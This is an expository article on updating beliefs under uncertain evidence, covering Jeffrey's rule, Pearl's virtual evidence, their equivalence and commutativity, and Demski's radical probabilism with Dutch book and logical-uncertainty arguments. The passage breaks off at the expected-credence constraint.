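# Pearl's virtual evidence and Demski's radical probabilism

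## Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Virtual evidence is a way of changing probabilities when something has shifted an agent's opinion but nobody can name the fact that the agent learned. The user states how strongly the evidence favours each possibility over the others, without describing the evidence itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the method in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In 2020 Abram Demski used it in "Radical Probabilism", an essay on the forum LessWrong, to describe rational changes of mind that follow no observation, such as those that come from further thought about a question. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had begun work in this area in the 1960s. He held that rational beliefs need not rest on certainties, a view he called radical probabilism, and gave a rule for revising beliefs without them.

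### Conditioning and what it assumes

Bayesians represent an agent's opinions as credences, which are degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. A credence of 1 means certainty that a proposition is true, and a credence of 0 means certainty that it is false. The propositions to which the agent assigns credences make up the event space, a fixed collection that contains the negation of each member and the conjunction of any two. A proposition outside the event space has no credence, rather than a low one.

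Where P(B) is above zero, the ratio formula defines the probability of A conditional on B:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Bayes' theorem follows in a line or two, because P(A and B) equals both P(A|B)P(B) and P(B|A)P(A). Its most convenient form compares two hypotheses, H and G, in the light of some evidence E:

P(H|E) / P(G|E) = [P(H) / P(G)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|G)]

The left side is the odds of H against G conditional on E. The right side is the unconditional odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under H divided by its probability under G. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, so the probability of disease given a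 positive test is 18/117, or about 15%.

All of this concerns the credences that an agent holds at one time. The 15% is a conditional opinion, and someone who has not yet seen any test result can hold it. When the result arrives, the Bayesian takes a further step and adopts the old conditional credence as the new unconditional one. This is conditioning. With P for the old credences and P′ for the new,

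P′(H) = P(H|E)

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the theorem does not justify the step. The axioms of probability constrain P and P′ separately, but not the change from one to the other. A patient who sees the positive result and settles on 40% violates no axiom, as long as the patient's other new credences are consistent with it. Conditioning is an extra assumption, and its defenders usually argue for it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

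In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey divides conditioning on E into two requirements. The new credence in E must be 1, and every credence conditional on E must stay the same, which is called rigidity. Together they imply that P′(H) = P(H|E), because P′(H) equals P′(H|E) when P′(E) = 1, and rigidity makes P′(H|E) equal to P(H|E).

Conditioning requires rigidity as well as certainty, as one of Jeffrey's examples shows. Half of the green jelly beans in a bag are lime-flavored and half are mint-flavored. Someone draws a bean and sees that it is green. Conditioning on "green" gives mint a credence of 1/2. But the person has also seen the shade of green. If they know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade, their credence in mint should be 2/3. If a reliable informant had instead telegraphed only the word "green", 1/2 would have been correct.

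In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) imagines that three people each toss a coin, and that a bettor who needs three heads learns that at least one of the first two coins landed heads. If the bettor learns this from a sign held up in front of a curtain, the probability that both of those coins landed heads is 1/3, as conditioning implies, and the chance of winning the bet is 1/6. If the bettor instead sees one of the two land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, while the other is out of sight, the probability that both landed heads is 1/2 and the chance of winning is 1/4. An orthodox Bayesian will answer that the bettor also learned how the news arrived in the second case, and should condition on that too. Yablo finds nothing definitively wrong with this answer but doubts that people can use it, since the circumstances of learning may register only unconsciously and be too much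 to reason with.

### The cloth by candlelight

In Jeffrey's best-known example, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight without becoming certain of its colour. The agent's credences that the cloth is green, blue or violet are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 before the inspection, and 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 after it. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) treats this as the canonical case of uncertain evidence.

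The agent can't have reached these credences by conditioning on a proposition about the colour alone. Conditioning on "the cloth is green" would push green to 1, and conditioning on "the cloth is green or blue" would rule out violet and leave the other two at 0.50 each. Conditioning on any such proposition reduces the credence in some colours to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor, whereas here green has more than doubled and blue has lost a sixth of its credence. The remaining candidate is something like "the cloth looks greenish in this light", but that phrase covers many different looks. To condition on the right one, the agent would have needed, before lighting the candle, an opinion about how probable that exact look was for each colour of cloth.

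Jeffrey took the new credences in the colours as given and asked how the agent's other credences should change. Suppose the agent sells cloth and wants to know whether this piece will sell. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling* (2023) sets up the example this way, with the chance of a sale depending only on the colour. Let that chance be 0.4 for green, 0.4 for blue and 0.8 for violet.

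The colours form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Call its members E₁, E₂ and so on. Any coherent credences satisfy the law of total probability, so the agent's new ones do too:

P′(X) = Σᵢ P′(Eᵢ) P′(X|Eᵢ)

So far this connects new credences only with other new credences. The link to the old ones comes from rigidity, which now has to hold for every member of the partition: P′(X|Eᵢ) = P(X|Eᵢ) for each i. Substituting gives Jeffrey's rule:

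P′(X) = Σᵢ P′(Eᵢ) P(X|Eᵢ)

The new credence in X is a weighted average of the old conditional credences, and the weights are the new credences in the members of the partition. For the cloth:

| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Chance of sale for that colour | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
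| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The agent's credence that the cloth will sell drops from 0.56 to 0.42, because customers prefer violet and the cloth is probably not violet. Rigidity is plausible here, since a glimpse of the colour has no bearing on what customers think of green cloth. Rigidity would fail if the candlelight also revealed a moth hole, because the hole would lower the chance of a sale for each colour. The old figures of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 would then be the wrong ones to average.

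Ordinary conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one member of the partition gets credence 1. If the agent carries the cloth into daylight and sees that it is violet, the new credences are 0, 0 and 1. Two of the three terms are then zero, and the credence in a sale is P(sale|violet), or 0.8.

A member of the partition can contain several possibilities. Jacobs discusses an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in which an object is red, blue or green with probability 1/5 each, or yellow with probability 2/5. A glimpse in a dim room leaves the agent 0.7 confident that the object is blue or green, the darker colours, and 0.3 confident that it is red or yellow. Jeffrey's rule gives blue and green 0.35 each, red 0.10 and yellow 0.20. The glimpse moves probability between the pairs but leaves the ratios within each pair unchanged, as rigidity requires. Blue and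 green are still equally probable, and yellow is still twice as probable as red.

### How much the rule demands

Jeffrey offered his rule as one permissible way to change one's mind, not as a more general compulsory rule to replace conditioning. He wrote of both rules that "neither is always right". Each is correct when its conditions hold and has no justification otherwise. An agent whose conditional credences change after an experience has therefore not broken Jeffrey's rule, because the rule did not apply. He expected that some cases would not fit the rule for any interesting partition and would need other principles.

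Among all the credence functions that give the partition its new values, the one that Jeffrey's rule produces is as close as possible to the old credences. Jacobs states this for total variation distance, which for a finite set of possibilities is the largest difference between the probabilities that two functions assign to the same proposition. Jeffrey knew of such results and took them to show that the proposed measures of closeness were good ones, not that the rule is rational because it disrupts the old credences least. In his view, rigidity already justified the rule.

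He also acknowledged that rigidity can be a weak condition. If a finite event space is divided as finely as possible, each member of the partition settles every question. Conditional on such a member, any proposition has probability 1 or 0 both before and after the update, so rigidity holds automatically. Jeffrey's rule then permits any change that doesn't raise a credence from zero, and he wrote that using it this way is "simply to start over from scratch". The rule is useful only when the agent can find a coarser partition that captures everything the experience directly bore on.

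How often that happens is unclear. *Updating Probabilities* examines agents who model the possible states of the world but not the process that produces their observations. For these agents, Jeffrey's rule is safe only if that process meets a restrictive condition, and the paper's examples suggest that the condition rarely holds in nontrivial situations. The jelly bean example is a simple case of the same problem, because the agent's observation carried more information than the partition could represent.

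### Must something be certain?

An older and more fundamental objection comes from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1946 that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." On this view, the agent in the candle example may be unsure of the cloth's colour but is certain of how it looked. If E is the full truth about how it looked, the agent has learned E for certain and can condition on it. Jeffrey's rule is then at best shorthand for that calculation. Munk and colleagues make a milder version of the objection. They argue that some evidence must have produced the new credences, and that it is clearer to include a variable for it in the model even when nobody knows what it was.

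Jeffrey answered with an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone is about to play a record of Shakespeare being read by an actor the listener knows is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. The listener has a credence of about 0.5 in each. A few words into the recording, the credence in Gielgud is about 0.9. Jeffrey granted that definite features of the sound caused the change and were good grounds for it. But the listener cannot describe those features in a sentence, and would not recognise the immensely long sentence that described them if somebody else wrote it down. Conditioning on the conjunction of everything the listener has newly become certain of would not work either, because that conjunction leaves out too much of what persuaded the listener. Most people are in the same position when they recognise a friend's handwriting or the smell of a familiar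 food, and Jeffrey saw nothing irrational in it.

Jeffrey's own rule requires much less from the listener. Suppose the listener wants to know whether the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this is likely if the reader is Olivier and unlikely if the reader is Gielgud, and hearing the voice changes neither of these conditional credences. The listener's new credence that the reader loved Leigh is the weighted average of the two, with nine tenths of the weight on the one for Gielgud.

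This seems right as an account of what people can do, but it is less effective against a critic who cares about what an ideal reasoner would do. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, presses a difficulty that Rudolf Carnap had raised with Jeffrey in letters of 1957. Jeffrey's rule starts from the new credences in the partition, and the difficulty is to explain where those credences come from. They cannot depend on the experience alone, because someone who knows that most of the tablecloths in the house are blue should respond to a greenish glimpse differently from someone who does not. The experience and the old credences in the colours are not enough either. Suppose a first look raises the credence in green from 0.3 to 0.6. A second look from the same spot should change it very little, while an equally inconclusive look from another angle should change it more. To treat the two differently,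 the agent has to keep track of which looks were alike, which is the kind of information about experiences that Jeffrey had hoped to do without.

Schwarz proposes enlarging the event space. A robot with a light sensor could have credences about mushrooms or tennis balls and also about extra propositions, one for each signal the sensor can send. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching proposition and conditions on it. The extra propositions need not describe anything and can be bare tags such as "A" and "B". For the ordinary propositions, the result is the same as a Jeffrey update whose inputs are the old credences conditional on the tag.

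So certainty can come back in, but only if the robot has, in advance, a credence for every possible signal under every state of the world. An engineer can build those credences into a machine, but it is hard to believe that the listener with the record has them, and conditioning is impossible without them. Jeffrey agreed that there are better and worse ways to respond to what one sees and hears, but he never supplied a formula for the numbers that go into his rule.

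## Pearl's virtual evidence and its equivalence to Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule takes as input the agent's new credences, which already combine the agent's new experience with its prior beliefs. Pearl's method in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* takes only the strength of the new evidence, which he calls virtual, or intangible, evidence.

### The procedure

The user chooses a partition E₁, …, Eₙ that captures everything the evidence directly bears on, and then judges the ratios λ₁ : λ₂ : … : λₙ. Each λᵢ is proportional to the probability that this evidence would have turned up if Eᵢ were true. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* describes the evidence itself as the outcome of an "ineffable learning experience". Multiplying each old credence by its λ, and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1, gives the new credences:

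P′(Eᵢ) = λᵢP(Eᵢ) / Σⱼ λⱼP(Eⱼ)

For any other proposition X, the same multiplication applies to the part of X that falls within each member of the partition:

P′(X) = Σᵢ λᵢP(X and Eᵢ) / Σⱼ λⱼP(Eⱼ)

Only the ratios between the λs affect the result. Doubling every λ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so 4:1, 0.8:0.2 and 0.004:0.001 are equivalent inputs.

In Pearl's example, a householder at work phones an unreliable neighbour to ask whether the burglar alarm at home has gone off. The neighbour rambles, and the householder can conclude only that such a conversation is about four times as likely when the alarm has sounded as when it has not. Nobody could have estimated the probability of that exact conversation in advance, since it was minute either way, but the 4:1 ratio is much easier to judge.

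Suppose that before the call the householder had a credence of 0.10 in a burglary, and thought the alarm would sound with probability 0.9 if there was a burglary and 0.1 otherwise. The householder's credence that the alarm had sounded was therefore (0.10 × 0.9) + (0.90 × 0.1) = 0.18.

| | Credence before | λ | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounded | 0.18 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
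| Alarm did not sound | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.54 | 1.00 |

The credence in a burglary rises from 0.10 to 0.24.

Pearl designed the method for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. Each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Here an arrow runs from "burglary" to "alarm". *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) describes how to add virtual evidence to such a network. The user adds a yes-or-no node whose only parent is "alarm", gives it conditional probabilities in the ratio 4:1 (such as 0.8 and 0.2), and marks it as observed. The rest is ordinary conditioning on the new node, which represents the evidence without describing it. Many network programs accept the ratio directly and never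 display the extra node.

The same step also works as a message between nodes. Pearl's *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* had already generalised likelihood-ratio updating so that the effects of new evidence spread through a hierarchy of variables in a single pass. In the alarm network, the conditional probabilities turn the pair (4, 1) at "alarm" into a pair for "burglary". The entry for a burglary is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and for no burglary it is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Multiplying these by the old credences of 0.10 and 0.90 gives 0.37 and 1.17, which normalise to a credence of 0.24 in a burglary, as before.

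*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) uses virtual evidence to add neural network predictions to a Bayesian network. If a prediction gives a variable a probability of 0.8, an observed child node carries that figure, and the Bayesian network keeps its own prior probabilities. But the 0.8 may already reflect how common a condition was in the neural network's training data, and treating it as a pure likelihood would then count that information twice.

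### Why likelihoods, and what they require

Double counting was also one of Pearl's reasons for asking for likelihoods. Suppose the householder summed up the call as "an 80% chance that the alarm sounded" and entered 0.8 into Jeffrey's rule as the new credence. The credence in a burglary would become 0.40 instead of 0.24. This would be correct if the 80% already accounted for how rarely the alarm sounds, and wrong if it expressed only how convincing the neighbour was. People and programs that gather evidence for others often cannot say what went into their conclusions, and may not know what the recipient already believes. If they report a likelihood ratio, the recipient can supply the prior. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) compares the two methods partly on how they specify the evidence. Jeffrey's input describes the effect of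 the evidence on the agent's beliefs, which also depends on what the agent believed before, while Pearl's input describes only the strength of the evidence.

The method has a condition of its own. Once the true member of the partition is fixed, the evidence must not depend on anything else that the agent wants to draw conclusions about. Writing e for the unstated evidence, this means

P(e | Eᵢ and X) = P(e | Eᵢ)

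By Bayes' theorem, we then have P(X | Eᵢ and e) = P(X | Eᵢ), which is rigidity. Pearl's condition is therefore equivalent to Jeffrey's, but it concerns how the evidence arose, and a user can often check it by thinking about causes. In the network, it means that the extra node has only one parent.

Pearl returned to the example of cloth seen by candlelight to show what can happen when someone applies Jeffrey's rule without this check. Suppose the question is whether the candle is made of a kind of wax whose flame gives little violet light. Before anyone lights the candle, the wax and the colour of the cloth are independent, so the credence in this kind of wax is the same conditional on green, blue or violet. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the colours, then averages three equal numbers and returns the old credence whatever the agent sees. But the look of the cloth depends on the flame as well as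 the dye, so seeing it should be able to change that credence. The remedy is to use a finer partition, with members such as "green cloth and ordinary wax", or to give the evidence node two parents, the colour and the wax. Jeffrey could reply that his rule doesn't apply here because rigidity fails. Pearl's complaint still has force, because the agent can't detect that failure from the old credences alone and has to think about what produced the look.

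Combining several pieces of virtual evidence requires a further independence assumption. If a second neighbour also provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4:1, the two ratios multiply to 16:1 and the credence that the alarm sounded rises to 0.78. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two conversations are independent given whether the alarm sounded. If the second neighbour is merely repeating what the first said, the second ratio should be 1:1 and the credence should stay at 0.47.

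### Translating one rule into the other

For a single update, Pearl's virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule can produce the same changes. Peng and colleagues credit Chan and Darwiche with the theorem for converting Jeffrey's input into Pearl's, and the proof is short in both directions.

Start with a virtual-evidence update, and write S for the total Σⱼ λⱼP(Eⱼ). The procedure gives P′(X and Eᵢ) = λᵢP(X and Eᵢ)/S and P′(Eᵢ) = λᵢP(Eᵢ)/S. Dividing the first by the second cancels λᵢ and S and leaves P′(X|Eᵢ) = P(X|Eᵢ). The update is therefore rigid, and it is the Jeffrey update whose inputs are

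P′(Eᵢ) ∝ λᵢP(Eᵢ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Now start with the new credences that Jeffrey's rule requires, and set

λᵢ ∝ P′(Eᵢ) / P(Eᵢ)

If λᵢ = P′(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ), then S is the sum of the new credences, which is 1. The virtual-evidence formula becomes Σᵢ [P′(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ)] × P(X and Eᵢ), which simplifies to Jeffrey's rule, Σᵢ P′(Eᵢ)P(X|Eᵢ).

The agent with the candle moved from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 for green, blue and violet to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Dividing new by old gives 2.33, 0.83 and 0.125, or 56:20:3 in whole numbers. Someone else can use these ratios with different priors. A person who knows that most cloths in the house are blue might start from 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. Multiplying by 56, 20 and 3 and normalising gives about 0.26, 0.73 and 0.01, so this person still thinks the cloth is probably blue. This partly resolves Carnap's difficulty about where Jeffrey's inputs come from, since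 the new credences now follow from the old ones and a separate judgement about the glimpse.

Neither rule can raise a credence from zero. Zero multiplied by any λ is still zero, and the quotient P′(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ) is undefined when P(Eᵢ) is zero. A λ of zero reduces the credence in its member of the partition to zero, and neither rule can raise that credence again. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) notes that at least one λ must therefore be above zero.

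### When one update follows another

The equivalence holds for each update separately, and the translation depends on the credences at the time. A fixed ratio and a fixed target that match at first can therefore give different results after another update. Suppose two propositions, A and B, tend to be true together and both start at 0.50. In the middle columns of the table, an agent uses Jeffrey's rule to set B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6. In the last column, the agent instead applies a ratio of 3:2 in favour of each.

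| | Start | After setting B to 0.6 | After then setting A to 0.6 | After two 3:2 ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.563 |
| A but not B | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| B but not A | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Neither | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.250 |
| Credence in A | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.656 |
| Credence in B | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.656 |

Setting B's probability to 0.6 raises A's to 0.56. Setting A's to 0.6 then raises B's above its target, to about 0.623. In the opposite order, A would end at 0.623 and B at 0.6. Applying the two 3:2 likelihood ratios instead gives 0.656 for both propositions in either order, because multiplication commutes.

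Translating the Jeffrey updates into likelihood ratios explains the difference. Moving B from 0.5 to 0.6 takes a ratio of 3:2, but moving A from 0.56 to 0.6 takes only 33:28, or about 1.18:1. The two updates have the same target but very different strengths, and the order determines which proposition gets the stronger one. Neither order works if the agent needs both credences to be 0.6. For such cases, Peng and colleagues impose the targets in turn, repeatedly, until the credences settle on values that satisfy both.

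Under Jeffrey's rule, the order in which an agent learns things can affect the agent's final opinion, and many philosophers have considered this a fault. In 1978 Hartry Field changed the rule's input to a number α for each experience. The update multiplies the odds on E against not-E by e^(2α), whatever those odds were, and updates of this form commute. Carl Wagner generalised the result in 2002 using Bayes factors, which are new odds divided by old odds. He argued that two agents learn the same thing when their Bayes factors are the same, not when they end with the same credences. Jeffrey updates commute if the Bayes factors match and, under mild conditions, only if they match. By the translation formula, the Bayes factor for Eᵢ against Eⱼ is λᵢ/λⱼ, so Wagner's measure of what an agent has learned is Pearl's likelihood ratio.

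Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's proposal gives repeated experiences far too much weight. Suppose a glimpse of the cloth raises the credence in green from 0.3 to 0.6. The odds go from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. If the same experience always multiplies the odds by the same factor, an identical second glimpse raises the credence to 0.84 and a third to about 0.95. By staring at the cloth for long enough, the agent could become practically certain that it is green without learning anything new. Jeffrey's own rule avoids this problem, because setting the credence in green to 0.6 again changes nothing.

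Garber's objection refutes the idea that an experience has a fixed factor, but it is much weaker against virtual evidence as Pearl used it. Two glimpses from the same spot are not independent given the colour, so the second should get a ratio close to 1:1, like the report of a neighbour who only repeats what another has said. But this means the ratio depends on what the agent has seen before as well as on the present glimpse. Multiplication by given ratios commutes, but an agent who has the same experiences in a different order may have to assign them different ratios.

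Background beliefs cause a similar problem. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* describes someone who already knows that a cloth is green but is unsure about the lighting. A glimpse of the cloth may directly affect only their opinion about the lighting, whereas it would affect the colour opinion of someone who knew the lighting but not the colour. So even the right partition can depend on what the agent already believes. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has argued that rules of this kind cannot both be independent of the order of experiences and let background beliefs affect what an experience supports. His argument assumes that each experience always goes with the same partition, which could be given up.

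### What "80% sure" means

The rules can also give different answers for a single update if two users interpret the same number differently. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* returns to the test for a disease that 1% of people have. This time somebody reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule weights the 15% chance of disease after a positive result by 0.8 and the 0.1% chance after a negative one by 0.2, which gives about 12%. Pearl's method treats the 80% as a likelihood ratio of 4:1 and gives about 3%.

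The translation formulas show that the two users disagree about the input. Before the reading, the probability of a positive result was about 6%. Raising it to 80% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 64:1, while a ratio of 4:1 raises it only to about 20%. If the users agreed on either the ratio or the new probability of a positive result, they would agree on the chance of disease.

Munk and colleagues go further, arguing that the two rules remain fundamentally different. They accept that either rule can be used to do the other's calculation, but call this "of purely algorithmic significance". They advise taking the statement of uncertainty literally. Suppose somebody times a falling ball to estimate gravity and records 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds. If the note describes a distribution for the true time, Jeffrey's rule applies. If 0.5 is the stopwatch reading and 0.05 is how far such readings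 scatter around the true time, the note describes a likelihood, and virtual evidence applies.

They ran three experiments, in each of which they stipulated which interpretation was correct and measured what happened under the others. The first used bell-curve distributions for an unknown quantity and a noisy measurement of it, with Jeffrey's rule as the correct treatment. When the prior was centred on −10 and the uncertain evidence on 2, both with a standard deviation of 2, the estimates work out at about −0.4 under Jeffrey's rule and −4.7 under virtual evidence. With a broad prior and precise evidence, the results were almost the same. In the second experiment, a student timed a one-metre drop at 0.43 seconds, and virtual evidence was the correct treatment. Both rules left the true value of gravity well within the plausible range, while a newer third method all but excluded it. The third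 experiment simulated seven transits of a planet across its star, with Jeffrey's rule as the correct treatment. The two rules gave significantly different estimates of the orbital period but similar estimates of the other orbital quantities. Because the experimenters stipulated the correct interpretation, the results show the effect of a misreading but cannot settle how to read an ambiguous statement.

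Munk and colleagues also prove that Jeffrey's inputs can conflict with the model they are applied to, which cannot happen with virtual evidence. The agent's new credences, averaged over everything the agent might learn, have to equal the old ones. Suppose a technician reads many test strips in the dark and always says either "80% positive" or "20% positive". If these were final credences, they would average at least 20%, but only about 6% of the strips are positive. The technician must be describing the strength of the evidence from each glimpse, so Pearl's method is the right one here. A technician who had already allowed for the rarity of positive results would hardly ever say 80%, and Jeffrey's rule would be correct when they did.

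Statements of uncertainty seldom come with this much background. In his talk *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning*, Jacobs (2025) raised the prevalence of the disease to 10%. The same 80% then gives a 26% chance of disease under Pearl's rule and 54% under Jeffrey's. Jacobs asked which figure a doctor should use, and said it was unclear in general when to use which rule.

In his next example, a patient takes the test three times and gets two positive results and one negative. Pearl's rule gives a 79% chance of disease. Jeffrey's rule treats the results as a distribution of two thirds positive and one third negative, and gives less than 50%. If the results are independent given the patient's condition, conditioning on all three gives 79%, and Jeffrey's rule leaves out the number of tests.

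Jacobs nevertheless bets that the human mind follows Jeffrey's rule, because people are sensitive to order. "Alice is sick. Bob visits Alice" leaves a different impression from "Bob visits Alice. Alice is sick." This is weak evidence, since readers take the order of the sentences as a clue to the order of events, and so a reader who used Pearl's rule would also respond to the two versions differently.

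## Demski's case for rational updates that are not conditioning

Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method both let an agent update without becoming certain of the evidence, but both leave credences conditional on each element of some partition unchanged, and both require something outside the agent to prompt the update. In "Radical Probabilism", Demski argues that a rational agent's updates need not meet either restriction.

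Demski opposes the doctrine that every rational change of belief is a case of conditioning. He calls it dogmatic probabilism, a term he takes from Jeffrey. He accepts the part of the doctrine that says an agent has credences at each time and that they obey the laws of probability, but he rejects three further assumptions: that an agent becomes certain of whatever it observes, that updates are rigid, and that only observations give an agent reason to change its credences. He calls the last of these empiricism.

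Demski disagrees with the dogmatic view mainly over rigidity and empiricism, and certainty matters least to his case. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes Jeffrey's remark that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots". Demski defends that possibility in an imagined dialogue, where Jeffrey points out that nerves are noisy, so a signal that was certain at one place in the brain would be only 99% certain at the next. But Demski also says that a radical probabilist may be certain of some things.

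### The Dutch book for conditioning

Demski accepts Dutch books as a test of rationality, so he has to answer the standard Dutch book argument for conditioning. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and a credence of 0.8 in B conditional on A, but will lower its credence in B to 0.6 if it learns that A is true. The agent treats its credences as fair prices. A bookie who knows all this first sells the agent two tickets. One costs $0.80 and pays $1 if B is true, with a full refund if A is false. The other costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if A is true. If the agent then learns that A is true, the bookie buys back the ticket on B at the agent's new price of $0.60.

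| Agent's gain or loss | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the ticket on B | −$0.80 | $0 (refund) |
| Selling the ticket on B back | +$0.60 | no sale |
| Ticket on A | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The agent loses ten cents whether or not B is true, because it no longer holds that ticket. If the agent were going to move to 0.9 instead, the bookie would buy the first ticket from the agent and sell it back later at the higher price.

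The bookie therefore has to choose whether to buy or sell a bet on A before the agent learns anything about A. If the agent might move to either 0.6 or 1.0, and the bookie cannot tell which, selling at $0.80 and buying back later gains $0.20 if the credence falls to 0.6 and loses $0.20 if it rises to 1.0. To guarantee a profit, the bookie needs to know whether the new credence will be above or below 0.8, but not its exact value. For example, selling would be certain to profit if the only possibilities were 0.6 and 0.7.

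If the agent knows this too, it is accepting trades that it could see will lose it money. If only the bookie knows, the agent is losing to somebody better informed, which is no sign of irrationality. Demski concludes that the argument applies only to updates that an agent can foresee. If the agent can foresee its response but won't become certain of anything, he thinks the argument supports only rigidity, and therefore Jeffrey's rule.

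Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives Jeffrey's rule from a more explicit assumption. Suppose that by the day after tomorrow an agent will have learned only whether p is true, and that its credence in q will then be 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if p is false. If some experience tomorrow changes its credence in p to 0.5, its credence in q tomorrow must be 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. Any other figure would let a bookie profit from the difference between tomorrow's prices and those of the day after. Skyrms emphasises that the argument fails without the assumption that the agent learns only about p, and that the argument for conditioning on p needs a similar assumption.

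More generally, Schwarz finds it hard to explain exactly how a willingness to accept losing bets makes someone irrational, and says he knows of no satisfactory statement of the argument. This is a problem for Demski as well as his opponents, because Demski's constraints also rest on betting arguments.

### Changes of mind that nobody can plan

Demski calls an update fluid if it breaks rigidity because the agent could not foresee how it would respond. Someone may have decided in advance that if a UFO landed in the garden, they would believe they were hallucinating, but have no idea what they would think if they saw a convincing proof that P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They would have to study the proof, and their conditional credences might change as they did.

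Demski admits that he would have little interest in such updates without logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates it with a computer running a known program. An observer may be unsure of the output because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they haven't worked it out. The observer needs an observation to settle the first question but can settle the second by thinking.

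Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. If the digit is even, then "the digit is even" follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require at least as much credence in a consequence as in what implies it, so the observer would have to be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. Finishing the calculation and conditioning on the answer would not change the observer's credences, because if they obeyed the laws of probability, they already gave the answer a credence of 1.

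New theories raise a related problem. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, yet the explanation still counted strongly in the theory's favour. A perfect Bayesian would have had the theory in its event space from the start and credited it as soon as the anomaly came to light, but physicists had to think of the theory first.

An agent may still be uncertain after thinking. For example, a quick test may show that a large number is very probably prime, and the agent then has to adjust its other credences to fit. Logical uncertainty gives Demski a reason to reject empiricism and a use for updates that stop short of certainty. It also explains why an agent might be unable to foresee its own updates, since the agent often cannot know the result of a computation without running it.

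Yablo rejects rigidity for a different reason. In his view, someone who learns that E is true often also gets hints about how it is true. That is why the bettor who needs three heads gave two heads a probability of 1/3 after reading the sign but 1/2 after seeing one coin. Yablo adds a case in which the bettor sees a coin heads up, a curtain closes and reopens, and the bettor sees a heads-up coin that may be the same one. If the bettor thinks it 3/4 likely that they have seen the first person's coin, and 3/4 likely that they have seen the second person's, the probability of two heads is also 3/4. In all three cases the bettor becomes certain of the same proposition, that at least one coin landed heads.

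This bettor could have planned each response in advance, so these are not fluid updates. A bookie also could not exploit the move to 1/2 after a single sighting. Given at least one head, the visible coin lands heads two times in three, which raises the credence in two heads to 1/2, and tails one time in three, which lowers it to 0. The average is 1/3, as conditioning requires. The orthodox advice is to condition also on how the news arrived, but this would not help with the digit of π, because the agent there lacks time to think rather than a more detailed description of what it saw.

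### Expected credence and self-trust

Demski argues that an agent isn't free to believe whatever it likes, even if a fluid update can take almost any form, because betting arguments still constrain its sequence of credences, though they can't rule out a single change on its own.

One constraint is that an agent's current credence must equal the credence it expects to have later. With Pₙ for the credences on day n, Eₙ for the average by the agent's lights on that day, and m for a later day,

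Pₙ(X) = Eₙ[Pₘ(X)]

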